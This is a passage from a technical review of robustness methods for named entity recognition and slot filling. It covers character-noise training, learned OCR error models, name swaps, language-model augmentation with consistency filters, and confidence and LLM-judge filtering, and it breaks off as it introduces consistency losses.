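In *NAT*, Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2020) developed character edits into a training method for NER on text with misspellings or errors from optical character recognition (OCR), the software that reads scanned pages. Their noise model is a character confusion matrix. Each row is an intended character, each column is a character that may appear instead, and each cell gives the probability of that replacement. The matrix also includes a blank symbol so that it can represent insertions, where a letter replaces a blank, and deletions, where a blank replaces a letter.

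The program alters each word in three steps, shown here for "york":

1. It puts a blank before the first letter and after every letter, which gives ·y·o·r·k·.
2. It draws a replacement for each of the nine symbols from that symbol's row. Most stay the same, but suppose that "r" becomes a blank and the last blank becomes "e".
3. It removes the remaining blanks, which leaves "yoke". The word keeps its label, I-city.

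For training, Namysl and colleagues used a simple matrix that makes insertions, deletions and substitutions equally likely and treats all letters alike. At a noise level of 10%, each blank has a 3.3% chance of becoming a letter. Each letter has a 3.3% chance of disappearing and a 3.3% chance of changing. The probability that a word of n letters survives intact is therefore

0.967ⁿ⁺¹ × 0.933ⁿ,

or about 64% for "york" and 38% for "cambridge". Long names change more often than short ones, as they would with a real recogniser.

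The tagger then trains on the clean sentence x and its noisy copy x′, both with the original labels y:

total loss = loss(x, y) + α × loss(x′, y).

The weight α sets how much the noisy copy counts. Keeping the clean sentence in training stops performance on ordinary text from falling. The program draws new errors on every pass through the data, so the tagger cannot succeed by memorising a fixed list of misspellings.

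Namysl and colleagues tried this with eight combinations of text representation and dataset, in English and German. F1 rose on all three kinds of test noise in every case, while clean F1 changed by between −0.3 and +0.6 points. These are the results for two of the English taggers on CoNLL-2003, one using BERT and the other using FLAIR, a character-based language model, together with GloVe vectors:

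| Test text | BERT: before → after | Recovery rate | FLAIR: before → after | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.9 → 90.8 | – | 92.1 → 92.6 | – |
| Simulated OCR errors | 68.2 → 79.3 | 49% | 76.4 → 84.8 | 53% |
| Misspellings, first collection | 65.7 → 75.4 | 39% | 75.1 → 83.6 | 50% |
| Misspellings, second collection | 85.1 → 86.2 | 20% | 87.6 → 90.5 | 65% |

Noise levels of 10% to 30% worked best, with α between 0.5 and 2. At α = 5, performance on clean text suffered.

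They also trained taggers with noise from a matrix estimated from real OCR errors, the same matrix that generated the OCR test noise. This helped slightly at most, so they concluded that developers do not need to know the exact errors in advance. However, the matrix altered characters one at a time, independently of each other. Random edits therefore already resembled the test noise closely, and a closer match could improve little.

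### Learning the errors from a real recogniser

Real OCR errors cluster, leaving some sentences perfect and others barely readable, whereas a confusion matrix spreads errors fairly evenly. Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2021), in *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling*, therefore learned the errors from real OCR output. They turned 10 million English sentences into images, using 90 fonts and random distortions, and ran the OCR program Tesseract 4 on them. They then trained a small translation model on the resulting pairs to turn clean text into misread text.

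The program makes noisy training sentences by sampling from this model instead of taking its most likely output, so the errors vary. One version translates each word separately, which keeps the labels in place. Another translates the whole sentence, aligns the result with the original using the fewest character edits, and transfers the labels along that alignment.

The table gives F1 on CoNLL-2003 for the word-by-word version. "Counted errors" means a confusion matrix estimated from the same OCR output.

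| Test text | Ordinary training | Random edits | Counted errors | Learned errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.5 | 92.4 | 92.6 | 92.8 |
| Tesseract 4, distorted images | 84.7 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 89.4 |
| Tesseract 3 | 80.5 | 85.6 | 85.3 | 85.4 |
| Human misspellings | 88.8 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 90.9 |

On Tesseract 4, the learned errors recovered 60% of the lost F1, against 42% for random edits. On the older Tesseract 3 and on misspellings, the two methods differed by no more than about 0.2 points. A realistic error model therefore helps mainly with the recogniser it was learned from. Random edits are still a sensible first step, since they gained 3.3 points on Tesseract 4, compared with 4.7 for the learned errors. If a developer knows which recogniser the system will use, the learned model is worth trying next, because it beat random edits on Tesseract 4 with as few as 1,000 sentence pairs.

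Correcting the text before tagging helped less. The spell checker Hunspell raised F1 on the distorted Tesseract 4 text only from 84.7 to 85.8, even though the researchers had added every word in the test set to its dictionary. Retraining the FLAIR representations on OCR output helped more. Combined with random edits, it raised F1 from 88.0 to 90.1 on the same text, and from 85.6 to 87.3 on Tesseract 3. The retrained and standard representations may also differ in other ways in their training, so the OCR noise may not account for the whole gain.

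Namysl and colleagues suggest the same approach for speech. A synthetic voice would read the training requests aloud, and the assistant's own recogniser would transcribe them. A developer could then align each transcript with its original and transfer the labels. This would capture errors that a homophone dictionary misses, such as "in d and" for "indian".

### What the recipes recover in slot filling

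Noise-SF is a harder test because its altered requests come from people and a speech recogniser, not from the program that alters the training data. Liu and colleagues trained on clean requests plus one kind of altered copy at a time and obtained these recovery rates:

| Tagger | Added noise | Typing errors | Speech errors | Paraphrase | Wordiness | Simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Character edits | 38.1% | 14.6% | −3.9% | 7.4% | 22.2% |
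| | Word deletion | 3.5% | 8.0% | 15.6% | 7.4% | 16.2% |
| | Word insertion | 6.3% | −2.2% | 1.3% | −2.2% | 3.0% |
| | Synonyms | 5.1% | 10.2% | 15.6% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| | Homophones | 19.7% | 11.7% | 15.6% | 5.1% | 18.2% |
| BERT | Character edits | 36.4% | 16.4% | −8.6% | −5.1% | −9.4% |
| | Word deletion | 3.1% | 12.7% | −6.9% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| | Word insertion | 7.0% | 9.7% | −3.4% | −2.5% | 5.9% |
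| | Synonyms | 7.0% | 9.7% | −3.4% | −2.5% | 5.9% |
| | Homophones | 16.4% | 22.4% | −3.4% | −16.9% | −2.4% |

Character edits gave the LSTM by far its largest gain in points, on typing errors. Its negative rates each correspond to a loss of only 0.3 points, which could be chance, but character edits did not help with paraphrases, and word insertion did not help with wordy requests. The clean score stayed within 0.3 points of the original throughout.

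Several recipes did poorly on the variation they seem designed for. Word deletion recovered less of the loss on simplified requests than character edits did. This may be because people also reword a request when they simplify it. The worker who shortened "i am looking for a museum to visit" wrote "please recommend a museum", and a deletion program cannot produce "please recommend" from the original. Similarly, wordy requests contain whole new clauses, whereas the insertion program scatters single words through the original.

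Liu and colleagues argue that character edits work because misspelled values force the tagger to use the context. This fits the results on typing errors but not those on simplified requests, where the tagger had less context to use and still improved by 2.2 points. Perhaps the edits also misspelled context words such as "people", so the tagger learned not to depend on any single cue. Testing this would require misspelling only the values in one training run and only the context in another.

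With BERT, character edits recovered almost as much on typing errors but slightly lowered the score on all three kinds of rewording. The average recovery was −7.7%, a loss of only about 0.6 points, from 87.5 to 86.9. Homophones did more harm, lowering the score on wordy requests by 2.0 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that BERT's representation of a word already shifts when its context changes and that training on altered copies makes the representation less stable, but they did not test this explanation.

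The BERT rows for insertion and synonyms are identical, including their clean scores. The two recipes gave clearly different results with the LSTM, so one BERT row is probably a copying error. The published results don't show which row is wrong, so neither is safe to use.

### Why noise has to match

Training on an altered copy teaches the tagger to give the same labels before and after that kind of change. If it often sees "cheap", "chep" and "cheep" with the label B-price, it learns to tolerate small differences in spelling. These copies don't include paraphrases of a request for a cheap hotel, such as "a place with a pricing structure on the cheap end", so the loss does not penalise a tagger that fails on them.

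Misspelling and rewording also change the input to a BERT-type encoder in different ways. The encoder splits text into tokens, which are often whole words, and a misspelled word may break into several unrelated fragments. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured this for five families of tokeniser. Replacing one letter changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, whereas deleting a whole word changed 1.0 to 1.7. Training on misspelled text gives the encoder little exposure to familiar words in a new arrangement.

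Tao and colleagues then trained BERT to judge whether sentences were similar in meaning, with and without misspelled copies in the training data. With 10% of characters altered, the ordinary model retained 52% of its performance on clean text and the augmented one 59%. Training on character noise helped only against character noise. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise protected just as well against altered characters, and the model stayed robust to missing words. This supports mixing types of noise in training when a system faces several kinds. However, the experiment did not involve tagging or paraphrases.

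Test noise made by a program can make a repair look better than it is, because it may closely resemble the training noise. Liu and colleagues' results for the same LSTM design on SNIPS, where a program altered the test requests, illustrate this:

| Added noise | SNIPS test noise | Points recovered | Noise-SF test noise | Points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | misspelled values | 22.0 of 38.2 (57.6%) | typing errors | 12.0 of 31.5 (38.1%) |
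| Word insertion | appended irrelevant text | 9.3 of 22.7 (41.0%) | wordiness | −0.3 of 13.6 (−2.2%) |
| Homophones | simulated recognition errors | 1.1 of 3.6 (30.6%) | speech errors | 1.6 of 13.7 (11.7%) |

The contrast is clearest for word insertion. Appended text leaves the original request intact and adds words that need no label, much as the insertion program does. People who write wordy requests also change how the value fits into the sentence. The datasets differ in subject and labels, so the similarity between training and test noise may not explain the whole gap.

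A second result on SNIPS avoids that difficulty because it comes from the same trained taggers. Word insertion lowered F1 from 85.0 to 82.1 when the test program joined sentences. The tagger may have learned that extra words never need labels, but some of the extra words in joined sentences can be values that need them.

Training noise does not have to match the test noise exactly to help, but it is hard to predict from a recipe's name which other kinds of noise it will help with. Homophone substitution recovered 19.7% of the LSTM's loss on typing errors, probably because many homophones, such as "cheep" for "cheap", look like misspellings. A developer should choose a recipe by its results on requests that people have reworded, and use program-generated noise only to check that training worked as intended.

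### Swapping names

Mention swaps address reliance on names more directly than spelling errors do. Lin and colleagues measured how far RoBERTa's score fell under the *RockNER* name swaps, then retrained it with three kinds of augmentation. The first replaced each name with another of the same type from the training data. The second replaced every letter of a name with a random letter but kept the capitalisation and small words, so that "Bank of China" might become "Rwqe of Tzxmo". The third joined the start of one sentence, up to and including a name, to the part of another sentence that followed a name of the same type.

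| Training data | Original test | Names swapped | Context swapped | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |
| Plus swapped names | 91.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 | 59.1 |
| Plus random letters | 92.6 | 66.3 | 86.4 | 60.0 |
| Plus joined halves | 92.0 | 61.1 | 86.9 | 56.5 |

Random letters worked best but recovered only 2.9 of the 29 points lost under name swaps. Ordinary swaps recovered 1.3 points but lowered the original test score by 1.0. Joining halves made the tagger less robust, possibly because many of the resulting sentences were ungrammatical. All three kinds of augmentation slightly lowered the score when the context changed.

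The small gain from ordinary swaps makes sense because they preserve the link between a name and its type. If "Chicago" is nearly always a location in the training data, swapping it with other locations puts it in new sentences, where it is still a location. The swaps break up memorised combinations of a name and a phrase, but memorising the name alone works as well as before. Random letters prevent this in the altered copies, so the tagger has to rely on capitals, small words and context.

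Taking new names from outside sources is a compromise. *An Experimental Study on Data Augmentation Techniques for Named Entity Recognition* (2024) distinguishes these swaps from those that reuse training names. Outside names have realistic forms, and a large enough supply would keep each one from recurring often. But they also add to the names the tagger has seen, so a higher score would not prove that it uses context better. To test that, the test names would have to be absent from the outside list as well as from the original training data.

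In slot filling, the choice of replacement list matters even more. Suppose "boston" is the departure city in 90% of the requests that mention it. If the program replaces departure cities only with other departure cities, that share will stay at about 90%. If it draws both departure cities and destinations from one common list, "boston" will be equally common in each role in the altered copies. With as many altered mentions of "boston" as original ones, the overall share falls to 70%, and the words "from" and "to" become more useful clues. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, so the developer should repeat the test with "boston" and "denver" after retraining.

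Swaps can also do harm. *Enhancing NER Performance in Low-Resource Pakistani Languages using Cross-Lingual Data Augmentation* (2025) warns that random replacement can produce implausible or even offensive sentences. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) compared two taggers trained for equally long on the same texts, one with organisation names replaced about half the time. F1 for organisations was 75.1 without the replacements and 68.2 with them, and the tagger trained with replacements made more false alarms and boundary errors. A shorter trial, which continued training an existing tagger, found no clear effect.

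The development texts in that trial were not altered to contain unfamiliar names, so the loss of useful name knowledge could partly explain the fall. Another likely cause is that the replacements fit their contexts poorly. In a separate check across 35 languages, only 97 of 140 replacements drawn at random from values of the right type and language passed review. Choosing values from similar contexts raised this to 107. But requiring a closer match leaves fewer values to choose from, until only the original fits.

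Some constraint on replacements still seems worthwhile. *SSDAU* (2026) restricted replacements by meaning and filtered the results for consistency when extracting entities and the relations between them. On average it did better than the noise-based methods it was compared with, even when every method added the same amount of data. The gains varied between models, and some combinations of model and dataset did not improve.

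## Generating varied sentences with a language model and filtering them for consistency

A language model can turn "i need a booking for 4 people" into "i need seats for 4" because it fills gaps in a sentence with words that suit the rest. A simple program cannot do this, though it can misspell or delete "people". The language model can also produce sentences that no longer fit their labels, so developers often add consistency filtering, in which a tagger labels each generated sentence and a program keeps the sentence only if the tagger's labels match the assigned ones.

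*PSSAT* combines generation and filtering for slot filling. It did better than the simple methods on most reworded requests, but the filter seems to account for only a small part of the gain.

### How PSSAT generates and checks sentences

The generator is BART, a language model that learns by restoring damaged text. Dong and colleagues use it in six steps:

1. They collect the text of two sets of tweets, without emoji or web addresses. The tweets need no labels, and people write them much more loosely than the clean training requests.
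2. They train BART on the tweets in two ways. In word masking, they hide random words for BART to restore. In context masking, they first pick out each tweet's keywords with a topic model, a statistical method that finds words typical of a subject, and then hide only parts of the rest. BART may replace one hidden part with several words.
3. They hide words in the clean training requests in the same two ways, and BART fills the gaps. The slot values always stay visible, so BART cannot change them.
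4. They label every new word O and leave the other labels as they were.
5. They train a tagger on the original and generated requests together, and use it to label the generated ones. They keep a request only if the tagger's labels match the assigned ones.
6. They train the final tagger on the original requests plus the generated ones that passed.

These are some of the published examples:

| Masking | Training request | Generated request |
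|---|---|---|
| Context | 5 people for the train please | 5 tkts R needed please |
| Context | i 'll be leaving kings lynn after 13:15 | i 'm gonna leave kings lynn @ 13:15 |
| Context | does it have 4 stars? | does that rated 4 stars? |
| Word | how about a museum? | how is a museum? |
| Word | i am looking for a hotel please | i am sorry for a hotel please |

A tagger that fails on "seats for 4" needs training sentences like the request for "5 tkts", where the number keeps its label even though the word "people" is gone. "I am sorry for a hotel please" makes no sense, but its labels are correct because "hotel" is still the type of place the user wants. A filter that only compares labels would therefore keep it.

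### Results on reworded requests

Dong and colleagues tested PSSAT on four kinds of variation from RADDLE, and repeated the LSTM experiment with one part of the method missing at a time. The F1 scores were:

| LSTM tagger | Clean | Speech errors | Paraphrase | Wordiness | Simplification | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 95.8 | 81.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 85.3 | 84.0 |
| PSSAT | 96.2 | 84.6 | 90.1 | 84.0 | 89.3 | 87.0 |
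| No filter | 96.3 | 84.0 | 90.0 | 83.4 | 88.3 | 86.4 |
| No word masking | 96.3 | 83.3 | 89.9 | 83.8 | 88.9 | 86.5 |
| No context masking | 96.2 | 83.8 | 89.6 | 83.5 | 87.4 | 86.1 |
| No training on tweets | 95.9 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 83.0 | 86.9 | 85.6 |

PSSAT recovered 27.0% of the loss on average, compared with 16.3% for homophone substitution, the best of the simple methods. It helped most with simplified requests, recovering 4.0 of the 10.5 lost points. F1 on clean data did not fall.

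Training BART on tweets made the largest difference, 1.4 points. Without it, the mean was 85.6, no better than the 85.8 from homophone substitution or random character edits. BART's general ability to fill gaps was therefore not enough to beat those methods, and the tagger seems to have gained from the informal style BART learned from the tweets.

The filter added about 0.6 points. It had almost no effect on paraphrases (0.1) and helped most on simplified requests (1.0). With three runs and no published spread, some or all of the 0.6 points could be due to chance. The gain is also no larger than the difference between the untreated LSTM's scores in this experiment and in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

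With BERT, PSSAT raised the mean over the four kinds of variation from 86.3 to 88.1. Without training on tweets it reached 86.7, so the tweets account for 1.4 of the 1.8 points gained. There is no BERT result without the filter. Dong and colleagues write that PSSAT was also best on every kind of variation with BERT, but homophone substitution scored higher on speech errors, at 85.8 compared with 85.6 for PSSAT.

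Two later papers report PSSAT results obtained with the original code. In *Noise-BERT*, PSSAT averages 85.7 on the same four kinds of variation, below both original results, though the paper does not say which tagger it used. There, PSSAT beats noise-aware training, which adds random character errors, by 0.6 points, compared with 1.5 in the original LSTM results. Dong, Zhao and colleagues give figures that match the original BERT results almost exactly, which suggests that they are the same results, not a new test. Both papers also share authors with PSSAT, so neither is an independent replication.

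On SNIPS, where a program alters the test requests, PSSAT raised the LSTM's average over three single kinds of noise from 72.8 to 80.3. Random character edits reached only 78.3, but they recovered 42.9% of the loss on the noise listed as homophones, which is almost certainly misspellings, compared with 29.3% for PSSAT. PSSAT did best with appended irrelevant text, where it recovered 50.7%.

PSSAT also led on combinations of noise. With all three kinds at once, it raised F1 from 45.7 to 53.9, while homophone substitution reached 47.2. This comparison leaves out character edits, which had a higher average than homophone substitution on single noise, although Dong and colleagues call homophone substitution the best baseline. PSSAT's lead on mixed noise might therefore be smaller than it looks.

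### Did the tagger memorise less?

Dong and colleagues conclude that PSSAT reduces the memorisation of mentions and contexts. Their evidence is a manual check of 500 outputs, in which they sorted the errors by cause:

| Cause of error | Untreated | PSSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Changed mention | 23 (38%) | 19 (40%) |
| Changed context | 16 (27%) | 11 (23%) |
| Position of the value | 12 (20%) | 9 (19%) |
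| Other | 9 (15%) | 9 (19%) |
| Total | 60 | 48 |

Errors from changed mentions fell by four, which could easily be chance with numbers this small, and their share of all errors rose slightly. The tagger improved overall, but not noticeably on unfamiliar mentions. Errors from changed context fell by nearly a third, which fits the claim better, though the difference is only five errors.

The design of PSSAT makes this pattern likely. Slot values stay visible during generation, so every new sentence repeats a value that the tagger has already seen with the same label. As with swaps within one role, "boston" is still labelled a departure city about as often as before. The words around it now vary more, so the name may become a more reliable clue than its context. Generated contexts can therefore weaken a tagger's dependence on phrases such as "for 4 people", but there is no obvious reason for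 them to weaken its dependence on names.

A swap test before and after the repair would settle this more directly than sorting errors.

### What the filter keeps and drops

Suppose a training request is "i need a cheap hotel for 4 people". BART rewrites it in three ways, and the program labels all the new words O:

| Generated request | Assigned label | Correct label | Tagger's label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
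| i need a cheap hotel in cambridge for 4 people | "cambridge": O | B-city | B-city | dropped, rightly |
| i need a cheap hotel in wisbech for 4 people | "wisbech": O | B-city | O | kept with a wrong label |
| cheap hotel , 4 of us | "4": B-people | B-people | B-stars | dropped, although correct |

The filter works as intended on "cambridge". BART has added a real value, the tagger recognises it, and the filter removes the sentence because the labels don't match. Keeping the sentence would have trained the final tagger to ignore a city.

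The assigned label is also wrong for "wisbech", an English town the tagger has never seen, but here the tagger makes the same mistake as the program, so the sentence stays in the training data. It teaches the tagger that an unfamiliar word after "in" needs no label. This would make the tagger worse at finding unseen cities, even though their context identifies them.

Checking generated sentences against a list of known values has the same weakness. *Augmenting Slot Values and Contexts for Spoken Language Understanding with Pretrained Models* (2021) drops generated requests that lack a required value or contain an extra one. It recognises extra values with a dictionary built from the training data, so it misses extra values that are not in the dictionary.

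"Cheap hotel , 4 of us" is labelled correctly, but the tagger tags the 4 as a star rating because it has not yet learned this way of giving a party size. The filter therefore drops the sentence. Keeping it would have provided a strong training signal, because the tagger gave the correct label for the 4 a low probability.

A filter can reduce the share of wrong labels but also remove much of the useful variety. In an invented example, a language model generates 1,000 requests, of which 200 have a wrong label. Of the 800 correctly labelled requests, 100 use phrasing that the tagger handles poorly. The filter drops 160 of the wrongly labelled requests and 80 of the 100 correctly labelled requests with difficult phrasing. Wrong labels fall from 20% of the data to about 5%, but difficult phrasing also falls, from 12.5% of the correctly labelled requests to under 3%. The real trade-off depends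 on the generator and the tagger.

BART can also make the label of a protected value wrong. If it changes "a train from boston" to "a train to boston", Boston becomes the destination, but the program still labels it as the departure city. A tagger that has memorised Boston as a departure city will give the same label, so the sentence passes the filter and adds evidence for the shortcut that the developer wants to remove.

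Difficult generated sentences are not always worth keeping, because a high loss often means that the sentence is bad. *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching* (2025) filtered 200 generated examples for text classification, partly by dropping those with the highest loss. Performance rose by 1.9%, even though only 68 examples remained.

*Filtering with Confidence* (2025), by contrast, notes that more complex rewordings can be more useful for training, provided they keep the original meaning. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) found that when language models wrote programs as training data, very strict checks discarded valuable solutions, while training without checks let poor ones dominate. A label mismatch alone cannot show whether a sentence is bad or merely unfamiliar, so the choice of judge (the model that checks the data) matters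 a great deal.

### A judge that has already seen the answers

PSSAT trains the judge on the generated requests and their assigned labels, then uses it to check those same requests. If "wisbech" appears in them with the label O, the judge can learn that label and return it. It may even learn to ignore "cambridge" if BART inserts the name often enough. The check then partly measures how well the judge has fitted the generated data.

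One advantage of this circularity is that the judge also trains on "cheap hotel , 4 of us" with the correct label, so it is more likely to label that sentence correctly and keep it. Circular training should therefore make the filter keep more sentences with wrong labels and more with difficult phrasing. That could be one reason why removing the filter lowered performance by only 0.6 points, but BART may also have made few labelling errors.

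Dong and colleagues did not publish the share of generated requests that the filter dropped or the share of wrong labels among those it kept. Both figures would help to decide between these explanations.

### Judges trained only on clean data

The simplest way to avoid this circularity is to train the filtering model only on the original, human-labelled sentences. *PromDA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) starts this way. It uses very little data, such as ten labelled examples for each type of name. To generate sentences, it uses the language model T5, leaving the model's parameters unchanged and training only a small set of added vectors, so that the model is less likely to copy the few examples it sees. T5 then generates whole new sentences from either a list of name types or a list of keywords.

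A BERT tagger trained on the original examples labels these sentences, and the program keeps those with matching labels. The kept sentences and the original ones then train a better judge, which checks the whole generated collection again. A sentence dropped in one round can therefore return in the next. On CoNLL-2003 news, the F1 scores were:

| Training data | F1 |
|---|---|
| Ten examples per type, nothing generated | 72.7 |
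| Plus generated sentences, no filter | 72.0 |
| Plus generated sentences, one round of filtering | 76.7 |
| Two rounds | 77.6 |
| Three rounds | 77.5 |

The generated data helped here only because it was filtered. The judge scored only 72.7, so it must have made many mistakes, but it still improved the data by 4.7 points in one round. Further rounds added little for NER but helped more with classifying film reviews. From the second round on, the judge has trained on some of the sentences it checks, so the check is again partly circular.

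The filter's effect was about eight times as large as in PSSAT, but using a judge trained only on clean data may not explain all of the difference. T5 writes new names and has to assign types to them, which leaves more room for wrong labels than filling gaps around protected values. PSSAT had tens of thousands of clean requests, so training its judge on those alone, with everything else unchanged, would be an easy and fair comparison.

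*MELM* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2021) also filters its generated sentences with a model trained only on the original data, but it generates new names and leaves the context unchanged. A language model replacing "European Union" might produce "Washington has", which fits the sentence but is not an organisation. *MELM* therefore places markers of the entity type around each hidden name and trains the language model to use them. With 100 English training sentences, the method raised F1 from 50.6 to 75.2, or to 70.0 without the markers. With 800 sentences, it raised F1 only from 86.4 to 87.6.

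These results do not show how much the filter contributed, because Zhou and colleagues did not test the method without it. Their judge probably also makes different errors from PSSAT's. A generated name carries a name label, so if the judge does not recognise it, the filter drops the sentence instead of keeping it. The filter would therefore favour names that resemble those in the original data, and could remove the irregular names that are most useful for training a tagger.

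*SSDAU* likewise concludes that replacing parts of sentences gives reliable gains only with a consistency filter. The case for filtering is thus fairly good when the generator changes the labelled words, but weaker when it changes only the context.

### Held-out folds

A developer can also divide the data into parts, or folds, so that each judge checks data it has not trained on. In *CrossWeigh*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2019) used this method to find human annotators' mistakes in CoNLL-2003. They divided the sentences into ten folds and trained a separate judge for each fold on the other nine. They repeated this three times with different random divisions.

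With ordinary folds, a judge can memorise labelling errors and fail to catch them. If annotators have wrongly labelled "Chicago" as a location in several sentences about a basketball team, the judge can learn the mistake from one fold and confirm it in another. Wang, Shang and colleagues therefore removed from each judge's training data every sentence that shared a name with the fold that judge had to check, so it had to rely on the context and the form of the name.

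The improvement depended on keeping shared names out of the judges' training data. The Flair tagger scored 92.87 with ordinary training, 93.19 with the full method, and 92.88 when the judges could train on shared names. Removing the same number of random sentences from the judges' training data instead gave 93.01. The standard deviations were about 0.1, so the benefit over random removal was small but probably real.

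The judges still flagged many correctly labelled sentences. Of 100 flagged sentences that the researchers checked, only 27 contained a labelling mistake. Dropping all flagged sentences would have removed almost three correct ones for every wrong one. Instead, Wang, Shang and colleagues multiplied a sentence's training weight by 0.7 each time a judge flagged it. A sentence flagged three times kept a weight of 0.34, so the tagger could still learn from it.

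Reducing weights would also suit generated requests, since "cheap hotel , 4 of us" would have less influence but stay in the training data. All versions of one request should go into the same fold, or the judge will train on near-copies of the requests it checks. Removing every shared value would be impractical in slot filling, where "4" and "cheap" occur in a large proportion of requests, so a developer could apply that rule only to open-ended values such as place names.

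### Confidence thresholds

A filter can use a model's confidence instead of a simple match. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the common practice of keeping examples that a strong model labels with high confidence, on the assumption that easy examples are probably correct. Like matching, this favours easy examples, which teach the tagger little.

Tokarchuk, Thulke and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation on Data Adaptation Techniques for Neural Named Entity Recognition*, tested two thresholds on sentences that BERT had partly rewritten. Their method resembles PSSAT's, and they also point out that a new name in the context keeps the wrong label O. One threshold required BERT to give each new word a probability of at least 0.5. The other required a minimum confidence from a tagger trained on the original data. They tried both on the best and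 the worst of their generated collections, using WNUT tweets and web comments:

| Generated data | No filter | Word probability | Tagger confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any words replaced | 51.7 | 54.3 | 51.2 |
| Only words next to names replaced | 56.3 | 53.3 | 51.7 |

With no generated data, the tagger scored 52.7. Filtering by word probability improved the poor collection but made the good one worse. Filtering by the tagger's confidence improved neither. Careful generation may have already avoided most wrong labels, so that the filters mainly removed useful variety. The filters also cut the good collection from 34% of the size of the original data to 14% and 10%, so the loss may come from having less data. Scores varied by up to 2.5 points between runs, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

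Without filtering, the same kind of generation did not help on CoNLL-2003, which is larger and cleaner. The tagger's F1 was 92.6 without generated data and at most 92.5 with it. Filtering the worst generated collection raised F1 from 91.5 to 92.4 or 92.6, roughly the score without generated data. The best filtered result, 92.8, was only slightly higher.

A tagger's confidence is also a poor guide to whether its labels are correct when the text comes from a different source than its training data. Wang, Xu and colleagues let a tagger label additional sentences and dropped the 20% with the lowest confidence. Adding sentences from the same news source raised F1 on CoNLL-2003 from 72.7 to 76.2, but adding general web text lowered it to 64.6. Copying PSSAT's use of tweets could cause the same problem, because a tagger trained on clean requests may be confident in wrong labels for text in an unfamiliar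 style.

For speech, a filter can apply a threshold to the recording instead of the labels. *I've Heard of You!* (2024) uses a language model to write sentences around unfamiliar names and a synthetic voice to read them aloud. Most of the errors came from the voice, so the method drops recordings that exceed a set noise level. A filter that only checks the written labels would miss a name that the voice mispronounced.

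### Language models as judges

Large language models now generate much of the training data for NER, and many studies check only its format. *Does Synthetic Data Help Named Entity Recognition for Low-Resource Languages?* (2025) keeps any correctly formatted examples it can extract from the model's answers. *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* also discards malformed answers, but its Fongbe data still contained wrong name boundaries.

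A language model can also act as the judge. Because it has learned from far more text than a tagger trained on the original requests, it may correctly label Wisbech as a town and "4 of us" as a party size where the tagger would not. Its mistakes are then less likely to coincide with the generator's, unless the same model does both jobs.

*Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (Plum, Bernardy and Ranasinghe, 2026) compares several such judges on Luxembourgish sentences whose labels came from links between Wikipedia articles. Each judge decided whether to keep a sentence. Two native speakers did the same for 500 sentences, then settled their disagreements. GPT-5 matched their final decisions in 405 cases, close to the 414 in which the speakers had initially agreed. On Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, GPT-5 scored 0.62 and the speakers 0.66. Two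 smaller models did no better than chance.

The overall figure does not show some serious biases. GPT-5 dropped every correct sentence with a name of the type "miscellaneous". GPT-OSS-120B dropped 52 of 71 correct sentences about people, and Gemma 3 dropped all 60 correct sentences without names. Training on data filtered in this way could teach a tagger that some types are very rare. Developers can check for this by comparing the number of mentions of each type before and after filtering. Plum and colleagues did not train a tagger on the unfiltered sentences, so their results do not show how the judge's decisions affected the tagger's performance.

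Language models also miss names, which matters for cases like "wisbech". If a judge misses a name that the program has labelled O, the wrong label passes. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) compared three sets of model-made labels for OntoNotes with the human labels and found F1 scores from 60.7 to 70.8. Missed names made up 58% of the errors in the weakest set and 31% in the best. The paper keeps all the sentences and adjusts their influence in training according to the type of error.

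Using two models can reduce this risk, depending on how the developer combines their outputs. *FiNERweb* (2025) has two models label the same text, requires each name to occur there word for word, and keeps names that only one model found. This catches more names that a single model would miss, but also produces more false alarms. For generated requests, the equivalent would be to drop a sentence if either judge finds a value among the new words. Dropping it only when both judges find one would leave more wrong O labels in the data.

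### Checking the filter by hand

People are still the best judges of whether a sentence is wrong or merely unusual, but they are slow. *A Hybrid Method for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* (2026) has linguists review every label that a language model produces. Each annotator in the Luxembourgish study spent six hours on its 500 sentences. At that speed, one person would have needed about 900 hours to check all 74,710 candidate sentences.

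Checking a sample by hand is enough to estimate the error rate. *LentEx* (2026), which generates data for a related extraction task, had people check 2,000 examples and found 91.5% of the labels correct. When the language model wrote the labels in a separate step, 91% were correct. The paper cites this as evidence that the model should generate text and labels in the same step, but with samples of this size, a difference of half a percentage point could easily be due to chance.

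The sample used to check a filter should include dropped sentences as well as kept ones. If people find many wrong labels among 200 kept requests, the judge is missing errors. If most of 200 dropped requests turn out to be correct, the filter is too strict, and giving such requests less weight would be better than removing them. Sorting the correct dropped requests by phrasing also helps show whether the filter is removing the rewordings that the tagger needs.

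The developer should then train one tagger on the filtered requests and another on an equally large random sample of the unfiltered ones. Any difference between the taggers would then come from which requests the filter kept rather than how many.

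## Training for the same output on original and altered input

Augmentation treats an altered request as another labelled example. If the training data contain "i need a booking for 4 people" and a misspelled copy, the tagger learns from each separately, and the loss never compares its two outputs. A consistency loss penalises the tagger when those outputs differ. It can help, but mostly as a supplement to labelled copies, because on its own it can produce a tagger that gives the same wrong answer every time.

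### Three forms of the loss

Liu and colleagues write the training objective as

total loss = ordinary loss + α × consistency loss,

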